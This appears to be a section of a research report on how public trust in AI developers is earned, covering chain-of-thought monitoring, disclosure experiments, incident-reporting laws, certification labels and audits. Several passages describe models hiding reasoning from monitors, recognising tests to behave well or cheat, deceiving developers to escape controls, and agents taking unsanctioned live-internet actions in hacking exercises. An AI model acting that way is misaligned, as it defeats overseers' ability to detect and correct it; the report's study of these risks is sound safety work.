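METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued along these lines in a 2025 post. Its title, as listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), describes reasoning as potentially "highly informative" despite being unfaithful. Hint tests may also make more serious misconduct seem harder to detect than it is. A model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything down because copying takes almost no thought, but a long, complicated plan is harder to carry out that way. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore assesses whether a person can read the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the output. If a model can take a harmful action only by reasoning in writing, a monitor has a chance to catch it.

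*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. This opportunity is fragile partly because models are improving. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Changes in design could have the same effect. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

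Training might also help to protect readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes experiments that rewarded models for reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour. This worked even on models whose reasoning had become less useful. Like Google's accidental penalty, the method puts pressure on the reasoning, but it aims to make the reasoning more informative rather than more acceptable. It is not yet clear whether the gains would last through further training or hold up in a model trying to evade the monitor. Other researchers are looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning in a model's internal computation, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*.

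*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that written reasoning must meet to be useful for monitoring, and proposes an indicator for each. Two of these are that the model needs to write down its reasoning to do complex tasks and that the text is readable. Members of the public can judge whether a model's reasoning is readable, but they cannot tell whether the company penalised the model during training for what it wrote unless the company discloses it.

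## When disclosure by developers raises trust and when it lowers it

The public can learn many things, such as how a company trained its model, only from the company. Disclosure is information that a developer or deployer publishes about a system, its risks or its use. The four kinds are admitting the use of AI, describing how a system works, publishing test results and risks, and reporting failures. Experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure on trust depends heavily on what it contains, but lawmakers often assume that all four kinds build trust. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's law on frontier developers, includes the legislature's finding that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

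### Admitting the use of AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how disclosing AI use at work affects trust. Trust fell in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure was mandatory or worded more gently, such as by saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

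In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the same researchers traced the loss of trust to people seeing someone who used AI as departing from normal practice, less committed to the job, and less authentic. The first impression should weaken as AI use becomes normal. The other two may last longer, because a student who wants a teacher's own judgement has reason to mind AI grading however common it becomes.

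The penalty for disclosing AI use gives people a reason to hide it, but trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use. If, for example, disclosure lowered trust by 18 percent and exposure lowered it by 30 percent, a person who cared only about being trusted would do better to hide the use unless the chance of exposure was above 60 percent.

These experiments measured trust in the people and firms that use AI, so they apply more to a bank or a newspaper than to a frontier developer, whose use of AI is already known. They do show that when someone discloses an unwelcome fact, the fact can reduce trust more than the honesty increases it.

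### Describing how a system works

An organisation can gain trust by disclosing its use of AI if people see a benefit in it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 British participants short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions officials did the work, and others had an AI system do routine tasks and explained its benefits. Average trust in government was 3.21 with the officials and 3.71 with the AI. But people also felt less in control with the AI, as the average on a seven-point scale of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 4.5.

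Some participants read an extra paragraph explaining that the AI system lacked transparency and that its decisions were hard to assess. Their sense of lost control reached 5.43, and their trust in government fell below the level seen with human officials. Paragraphs about the state's growing dependence on AI, or about the difficulty of challenging its decisions, had about as negative an effect. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of people wanted the state to use less AI, depending on which drawback they had read about.

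Because the three drawbacks had similar effects, the experiment does not show that opacity is especially harmful. The paragraph about opacity also raised concerns about data privacy. No participants read about a government that had opened its system to scrutiny, so the results do not show whether doing so would restore trust.

Explanations seem to improve a company's reputation. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies that differed on five traits. Each trait had three levels, which makes 243 possible companies, and the analysis used each person's grades for 27 of them. A company at the lowest level of every trait received an average grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much each improvement added.

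| Trait | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the technology | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Attention to society | Envisions benefits for society: +0.69 | Also acts on customer feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows national ones: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large public dataset: +0.43 | Small dataset made for the task: +0.02 |
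| Reliability | Works in some complex settings: +0.12 | Works in many complex settings: +0.14 |

Full explanations added about 13 times as much as the highest level of reliability. People may still care about performance. The descriptions of reliability covered the range of settings a system could handle but gave no failure rates, and Bansak and Paulson found that error rates strongly influenced people's choices.

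Participants in the experiment never saw an explanation. They read only that the company provided one, and nothing indicated that they would understand it. A company with an unsound system could have earned the same trust by publishing a document that nobody read. A more charitable interpretation is that people took full explanations as a sign that experts could examine the technology. Their trust would then be reasonable if experts did examine it and the public heard about any problems they found.

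### Publishing risks: the vaccine experiments

The best evidence on what companies lose by disclosing a product's drawbacks comes from vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read a description of a vaccine that was vague and reassuring, specific about its good features, or specific about its bad ones.

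People who read about a vaccine's bad features became less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitancy caused by candour rests on reasons, which authorities can still answer. Further reassurance is unlikely to help if people suspect its source of misleading them.

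Disclosing uncertainty also protects trust against later bad news. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read a government announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness and then information that conflicted with it. Those who had read a confident announcement lost more trust than those who had read an uncertain one. In a survey experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues found that giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make people doubt the figures. When the results were later at the bad end of the range, confidence in the vaccine fell less among people who had been given the range.

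Admitting uncertainty does not help when the uncertainty is exaggerated. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced a statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Readers of the new text considered vaccines riskier and trusted the health authority less, even though the text sounded more modest. The earlier studies tested disclosure of drawbacks or of uncertainties that the evidence left open, but the evidence on vaccines and autism was fairly clear. Candour therefore seems to protect trust when it is proportionate to the evidence, and a company that attached the same serious warning to every model would probably not benefit.

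### Whether candour would protect trust in an AI company

No experiment appears to have directly replicated the vaccine studies with a frontier developer disclosing the risks of its own model. The closest is the experiment on AI in government, in which describing the drawbacks lowered trust. But it presented the drawbacks as facts about the system, so participants had no particular reason to credit the government with honesty. The experiments also made different comparisons, since Petersen and colleagues compared candour with vagueness about the same vaccine, while Wuttke and colleagues compared a flawed AI system with human officials.

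The vaccine results may not carry over to AI. Unlike a health authority, an AI company profits from the product it describes, and it starts with much less public trust. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon also advertises the model's capabilities, so a suspicious reader can take it as marketing. People can also refuse a vaccine after reading about its side effects, but they often cannot refuse an AI system that their bank or employer has chosen, so learning about its risks may only make them feel less in control.

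However, the finding about later contradiction should apply to AI at least as strongly. Developers release models before anyone knows all their faults, and more faults usually emerge after release. When they do, a company that called its model safe without qualification will lose more trust than one that gave a range for the risk.

Candour has a commercial cost even if it builds trust. A health authority might tolerate lower acceptance to protect its long-term credibility, but for a company, lower acceptance means lost sales. It may still be the right outcome for the public. If a risk report leads people to stop using a model for something it does badly, their reliance on it becomes better calibrated.

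### Reporting failures

Cruise lost the trust of regulators by giving an incomplete account of its driverless taxi crash. Similarly, in the experiments on admitting AI use, people were trusted less when others exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. Both suggest that a company should report its own failures early, but the case for doing so is weaker when nobody is likely to find out.

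New laws make some of these reports compulsory. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will allow 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Most incidents that California's law covers involve death, injury or enormous damage. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Many near misses, which safety engineers in other industries study closely, would not have to be reported.

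The reports will do little to inform public trust, because both states exempt them from public records laws. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. If the summary showed six incidents in a year, readers could not tell whether one developer had all six or six developers had one each. If the total rose from four to six, they could not tell whether models had become more dangerous or companies had become better at noticing problems. Confidentiality does have a purpose, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone make it happen again, and companies may report more fully when they do not fear bad publicity. But it also prevents people outside government from using a particular company's record to decide how much to trust it.

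### What developers must publish

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York replaced the original text of its RAISE Act with a version that closely follows California's law, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. A large developer that fails to publish a required document could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety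 and Education (RAISE)*.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Companies give much of the documentation under the code to regulators or to businesses that build on the models, and have a narrower duty to publish.

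| | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Signatories publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| With each new model | All frontier developers publish basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions; large ones add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Signatories publish a summary of results and safeguards, under the same condition |
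| What they may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation of each redaction where possible | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

Both American laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But Annenberg's surveys found that many people's distrust concerns privacy and data security, and a summary of weapons tests will not cover what a company does with their conversations.

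### Openness that its audience can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the best-known argument against equating openness with trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that transparency removes secrecy, but that deception is what damages trust, and publishing large amounts of material can deceive people as well as inform them. People place trust well when they can check what others tell them, ask questions and judge the answers. More information does not help those who cannot do any of this. The Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which O'Neill helped to write, developed this idea into four conditions, that information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable by the people it is meant for.

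Frontier developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and some also publish separate risk reports. Anyone can download these documents, and journalists and motivated readers can understand the main findings, but the findings are hard to assess. A short label might be more usable for other readers.

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a model refused 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know who wrote the requests, whether any used real attackers' tricks, who decided what counted as a refusal, and how much harm the other 1 percent could do. Young's tests of stated reasoning showed that the method of judging can matter as much as the model.

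Outside researchers can repeat some tests on a released model and publish the results, but they cannot do this for unreleased versions or check how a company uses its models internally. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon candidly described a training run in which a penalty Google had introduced by accident made shortcuts harder to see, but readers could not verify this account. Reports by external reviewers can fill some of these gaps, although companies sometimes redact those too.

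System cards can still be useful if O'Neill is right. The public can benefit from documents it never reads if experts assess them and people can tell which experts to believe. Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, so an employee or regulator who knows that a company skipped a promised test can point to the broken commitment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify the disclosures. Such disclosure may make companies more trustworthy even if it does not change how much the public trusts them.

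### Why publishing bad news can look worse than silence

A developer that publishes a long account of its model's misbehaviour gives journalists and rivals plenty to quote. Another developer can avoid this by publishing nothing, even if its model is worse. Whether silence helps the developer depends on what people infer from it.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why withholding information might bring no advantage. Suppose every developer has a reliable safety score between 0 and 100, and everyone assumes that a developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of those that don't. The silent developer with the highest score could then improve its reputation by publishing. Once it does, the average among the rest falls, so the next highest has a reason to publish, and this continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing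 to gain.

This breaks down if some people don't think about what silence means. Suppose scores are evenly spread and a share *s* of the audience is sceptical in the way just described, while everyone else gives a silent developer the overall average of 50. If all developers scoring below *t* stay silent, sceptics will rate them at *t*/2. A developer scoring exactly *t* does equally well either way, so

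*t* = *s* × *t*/2 + (1 − *s*) × 50

which gives *t* = 100(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). If everyone is sceptical, *t* is 0 and every developer publishes. If nobody is, the worse half stay silent. If half the audience is sceptical, developers scoring below 33 stay silent, and people rate them at 33 on average. An honest developer that publishes a score of 30 will then look worse than a silent one that scored 5.

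People are probably not sceptical enough when information is missing. In laboratory disclosure games, the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that people judged missing information too generously. Scepticism is even harder with AI, because the public often does not know that a test exists, and a developer may be silent simply because it never ran the test.

A legal duty to publish removes much of the advantage of silence. A missing report becomes a violation that a regulator can punish, and people who notice it have good reason to suspect the worst. Candid companies get less credit for honesty when publishing is required, but they no longer have to compete with rivals who say nothing.

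Developers can still choose what to look for. The American laws let each large developer define its own thresholds and require it to summarise the assessments it does under its own framework. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One runs 200 difficult tests and reports eight failures, while the other runs 20 easy tests and reports none. Both have obeyed the law and reported truthfully, but the more careful company looks worse. If the public's trust followed those reports, companies would learn to test less thoroughly. To prevent that, developers would all have to run the same tests, or someone else would have to choose the tests for them.

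## How certification labels and audit results change public trust

Even if someone other than the developer chooses the tests, the public still has to learn the results. Few people will read an audit report, which describes a structured examination of a developer's systems and practices against its claims or a standard. Many more could understand a certification label, a mark showing that a product has met a standard, such as an organic food label. Experiments with AI labels provide the most direct evidence on whether the result of a safety check would change what people trust. Most have found that a label raises trust, but few have tested whether a more rigorous check raises it more.

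### What a label does to trust

De Almeida and colleagues ran three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with a short explanation, and others saw no label. The second experiment added a more detailed label listing a European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one.

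| | Experiment 1 (128 people), simple label | Experiment 2 (232 people), simple label | Experiment 2, detailed label | Experiment 3 (846 people), detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.95 | +2.06 | +2.63 | +0.79 |
| Goodwill and integrity | +0.84 | +1.53 | +1.97 | +0.94 |
| Intention to use | +1.10 | +2.21 | +2.46 | +0.64 |

The third experiment had the best sample, which roughly matched the British population on age, gender and ethnicity. It also produced the smallest gains in perceived competence and intention to use. The gain in perceived competence was still about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a label consisting of a logo and a paragraph of text. But the average intention to use a labelled system was 4.04, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so on average the label only moved people from mild reluctance to indifference. The effect was about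 the same for a system that judged job applications as for one that recommended music.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The simple label raised ratings about twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same scenario and recruited mostly young, well-educated people through social media. The researchers did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label. In the third experiment, people in the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered their ratings and widened the gap. The goodwill scale also included statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", so the label led people to credit software with a concern it may be unable to feel.

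In the third experiment, each participant rated two systems, and labelling one also lowered trust in the other. Participants who saw a label on only one system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence on average, compared with 4.21 from those who saw no labels. They were also less inclined to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). Participants did not know whether the unlabelled system had failed an audit or had never had one.

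In an earlier study of a real label, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Outside auditors check each service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and the company must fix any failures before it gets the label. Survey respondents rated their trust in AI for one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, first without the label and then with it. On a 100-point scale, trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

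Scharowski and colleagues concluded that labels have more effect when more is at stake, but de Almeida and colleagues did not find this. The two results are closer than they look because, in the Scharowski survey, trust in low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise. For both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, the label raised trust by just under a fifth of the gap between its starting level and complete trust. Because the same people rated their trust twice, some may also have raised their second rating after guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, although the researchers state that it had no part in their work.

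Only 55 percent of respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Some interviewees pointed out that it gave no accuracy figures and could therefore encourage "blind trust". They also found parts of it hard to interpret. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

Labels do not always increase trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports the researchers' explanation that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect when a system is very trustworthy or very untrustworthy.

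The effect of certification on trust may also fade with use. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises a 2026 experiment with 644 people in which certification raised trust before people used a system, but less so afterwards. When systems proved unreliable, the certified ones fell further short of people's expectations, which reduced trust in them more than in uncertified ones.

### Who does the checking

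People care a good deal about who awards a label. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, ran conjoint experiments on certification with 203 Germans. The certifying organisation had the most influence on how trustworthy the AI seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate influence, while self-certification and codes of conduct had hardly any. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants rewarded firms for performing AI audits but valued internal audits less than external ones.

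When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award labels, 49 percent of respondents named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. Americans may be warier of a government label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to direct testing by the government. This fits their low confidence in the government to regulate AI and suggests that a certifier people trust in one country may have little credibility in another.

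People who work with AI are less united. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The practitioners' trust depended strongly on the credibility of the labelling authority, but they disagreed about whether developers could certify themselves. One thought the label was very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

People have good reason to prefer an outside checker, since a company that certifies itself is only repeating its own safety claim. But an independent body can still be lenient or incompetent, and people who look only at its name will not notice. The German participants did pay some attention to what the certifier had examined. For high-risk uses, they considered certification of the AI application itself more trustworthy than certification of how the company had developed or managed it.

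Online shoppers seem less discerning. Ecommerce News' *Online shoppers also trust fake trustmarks* describes a study in which an invented trustmark was better known than some real ones. Shoppers knew little about what the marks stood for, but the marks affected their trust no less for it. If people treat AI labels the same way, they will respond to features such as a logo and an official-sounding name rather than to what was checked.

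### What voters want from an election audit

Election audits allow a better test of this worry because researchers have varied both the auditors' methods and their findings. After many American elections, auditors recount a sample of ballots and compare the result with the original count. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a working draft by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,000 Americans chose which of two counties' election results gave them more confidence.

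| Feature of the audit | Raised confidence | No clear effect | Lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability of the results | Posted publicly (largest gain of all); given to the media | – | Not shared with the public (largest loss of all) |
| Share of ballots recounted | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Who conducted it | Outside contractor | Local or state officials | – |
| Discrepancy found | 10 ballots | 0 or 100 ballots | – |

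The size of the discrepancy had no consistent effect, and a second experiment gave a similar result. People who read only that audits had not changed the outcome of a presidential election were no more confident that the right candidate had won than people who read nothing about audits. Those who also read that one state's count had been off by 0.02 percent were about 6 points out of 100 more confident. When the reported error was 1 percent, confidence rose by almost exactly the same amount.

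Jaffe and colleagues consider this rational, because the audits had confirmed the winner and a small number of miscounted votes gave no reason to doubt the outcome. Voters did respond to some signs of rigour. A recount of 10 percent of the ballots is more thorough than a recount of 1 percent, and publishing the results lets other people examine them. None of the audits found that the wrong candidate had won, so the experiments do not show how voters would respond to such a finding.

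An election audit mainly has to establish whether the count picked the right winner, so most small errors don't matter. An AI audit rarely has such a clear yes-or-no answer. If auditors find that a model helps with one dangerous request in a hundred, somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable, and the public may reasonably care about the exact rate.

Who conducts an audit can also become a partisan issue. Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors for election audits, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired outsiders to review the 2020 presidential vote and Democrats attacked the reviews as biased. Supporters of the two parties otherwise reacted to audits in mostly similar ways, even though they disagreed sharply about how often officials miscount ballots. AI audits could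 lose this similar response across parties if one party came to see the auditors as allies of the other.

*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* describes another survey experiment, which used real data from one jurisdiction's audit. Graphics that summarised the audit's process, its results or both all made people more confident in that jurisdiction's elections, but the effect seemed limited to that jurisdiction. Trust in AI would need to be just as specific, since a good audit of one developer is not evidence about its rivals.

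### How much a label should change someone's mind

The value of a label depends on how often unsafe systems get it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 AI systems are safe and 400 are unsafe. A strict certifier passes 95 percent of the safe systems and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. A lax certifier also passes 95 percent of the safe systems, but it passes 90 percent of the unsafe ones too. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system with the strict label is safe:

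P(safe | label) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 88%

For the lax label, 0.90 replaces 0.20, so the chance that the system is safe is 0.57 / 0.93, or about 61 percent. The strict label raises the chance of safety by 28 percentage points, compared with one point for the lax label. Someone who trusted both labels as if they were strict would overestimate the chance of safety by 27 points for every system with the lax label.

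The same reasoning shows what people should infer from a missing label.

| | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that get the label | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Unsafe systems that get the label | 80 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Chance that a labelled system is safe | 88% | 61% |
| Chance that an unlabelled system is safe, if all systems take the test | 30 of 350, or 9% | 30 of 70, or 43% |
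| Chance that an unlabelled system is safe, if only half take the test | 315 of 675, or 47% | 315 of 535, or 59% |

If testing is compulsory and strict, a missing label is a serious warning. It is a weaker warning if the certifier is lax, and few systems lack the label in that case. The last row assumes that testing is voluntary and that developers of safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to apply. A missing label then means much less, because most unlabelled systems never took the test. Scharowski and colleagues likewise note that voluntary labels can signal trustworthiness more easily than untrustworthiness. A certifier could reduce the problem by publishing the names of systems that failed or by awarding grades.

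De Almeida and colleagues found that trust in unlabelled systems fell. That fall would be reasonable if most systems had taken a strict test, but if certification were slow or expensive, it would unfairly harm mainly small developers who had not yet completed the process.

Competition between certifiers can make a strict label worthless. Suppose both certifiers operate and the public cannot tell their labels apart. Developers of unsafe systems will go to the lax certifier, where they are far more likely to pass. If they all do this and developers of safe systems use either certifier, 570 safe systems and 360 unsafe ones will be labelled. The chance that a labelled system is safe falls back to 61 percent, and the strict certifier's work adds nothing to what the public knows. Interviewees in the Swiss study complained that there were too many organic food labels to keep track of. Some manufacturers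 also put the EU's CE mark on products that do not meet its standards.

People can respond to a certifier's strictness only if they can find out about it. A label does not normally show what share of unsafe systems are certified, and the certifier may not know. It could estimate the share by giving its auditors systems with planted faults and counting how many they pass.

### Certifying real-world outcomes

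Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, propose basing certification on what AI systems do in actual use. They argue that careful companies gain little because buyers cannot tell them from companies that make the same promises in their marketing. Buyers then discount everyone's claims, as in George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where sellers of good used cars cannot get a fair price. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing laws, standards, labels and other tools and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label scored well as a signal to the market.

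Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that an independent body examine deployed systems, including the people and procedures around them, and award a label with several tiers. The lowest tier would use evidence that many companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. For a system that helps a hospital read scans, the certifier might check whether doctors missed fewer cancers after its introduction. The researchers hope that demand from buyers would spread the label without a law, as happened with SOC 2, a data security audit that companies began to require of their suppliers.

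Certification of this kind would address the interviewees' complaint that labels leave out performance. It would also be harder for a model to earn by recognising a test and behaving well only during it, because the evidence would come from ordinary use. This approach also matches the German participants' preference for certifying the application itself when the risks are high.

Outcomes are poor evidence about rare disasters. A model may go a year without helping anyone build a weapon only because no capable user wanted one. Outcome evidence also takes time to collect, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Even a clear improvement can have other causes, since a hospital that buys an AI system may hire more radiologists in the same year. A frontier model also has thousands of uses, so good results in one hospital would justify a label for that hospital's system but not for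 the model in general.

A label that covers both safety and benefit could also mislead people if a very useful but somewhat dangerous AI system could earn it. LEED, a green building label that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite as an example, gives partial credit in several categories, so a building can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. AI certification should not allow usefulness to make up for danger. The proposal includes a minimum standard for risk, but as with any label, its value would depend on how many unsafe systems met that standard. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, promotes this kind of certification, and the paper relies more on comparisons with other industries than on evidence of how the public would respond.

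### An experiment on the rigour of the check

No published experiment appears to have varied only the rigour of the AI safety check behind a label. Jaffe and colleagues came close when they varied the share of ballots that auditors recounted, as did the experiment with 644 people, which compared certified systems that worked well with ones that did not. But neither shows whether people would trust an AI system less if its label came from a weaker test.

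To test whether trust in a model is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues would handicap the model. A similar test for certification would weaken the check. All participants would read that 60 percent of AI systems are safe, then see the same system with the same label from the same organisation. One group would also learn that auditors choose the tests, and that 95 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones pass. The second group would learn that companies choose their own tests, and that 95 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of unsafe ones pass. If trust depends on what the check involves, the first group should put the chance that the system is safe near 88 percent and the second near 61 percent. If the two groups give similar answers, they are responding to the label's form.

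The experiment should also vary the result, so that some participants read that the system failed or met only some of the criteria. It should measure reliance as well as trust, for example by letting people stake money on the system's advice. It would not be expensive, because about 175 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is less than half the label's effect on perceived competence in de Almeida and colleagues' largest experiment.

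A third group should see the label with no information about pass rates, because that is how most people would encounter it. If this group's estimates were close to those of the group that knew the test was strict, that would mean people assume a label is strict unless they hear otherwise. A lax certifier could then sell developers a label that the public would trust as if the test were strict.

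## Which safety claims evidence can establish

A strict certifier needs a test that most unsafe systems fail, and whether such a test exists depends on the safety claim on the label. A model can be shown to be capable of finding a flaw in a piece of software by having it find one, but proving that it would never deceive its developer may be beyond any current test. The premise that evidence can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones therefore holds for some safety claims and is doubtful for others.

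### What makes a claim verifiable

The idea of basing trust in AI on claims that outsiders can check owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Many companies had published ethics principles by then, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared the situation with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft manufacturer depends on the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, and very little on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

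Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. This standard is much weaker than mathematical proof, but it requires precision. In one of their examples, a company promises to follow the data protocols it has specified, and an auditor could check that promise against the company's records. But hardly any observation could contradict another of their examples, a promise to act in line with society's interests. They thought vagueness was perhaps the greatest obstacle to checking developers' claims, and accepted that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

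Verifying that a company ran a test does not establish what the test shows. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss ways to ensure that evaluators test the right model and that neither side can tamper with the process. They warn that even with these safeguards, many important properties may remain unverifiable because the science of testing models is still young.

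### Claims that tests can support

The easiest claim to establish is that a capability or behaviour is present, because one clear case is enough. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises with the models' safety filters switched off. Willison (2026) quotes its report that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two exercises. These results show that the models sometimes behave this way, but they are poor evidence of how often the models would do so in ordinary use, where the filters are on. Evidence of a capability can also mislead if the model saw the answers during training. A model may also work out that a task is a test and use that to cheat, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench*.

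Showing that failures are rare requires a large sample. Under the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* tests with no observed failures is 3/*n*, but this assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *s*, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). For example, if the testers, or the AI model grading the answers for them, caught half the failures, 3,000 test conversations with no observed failures would support a limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

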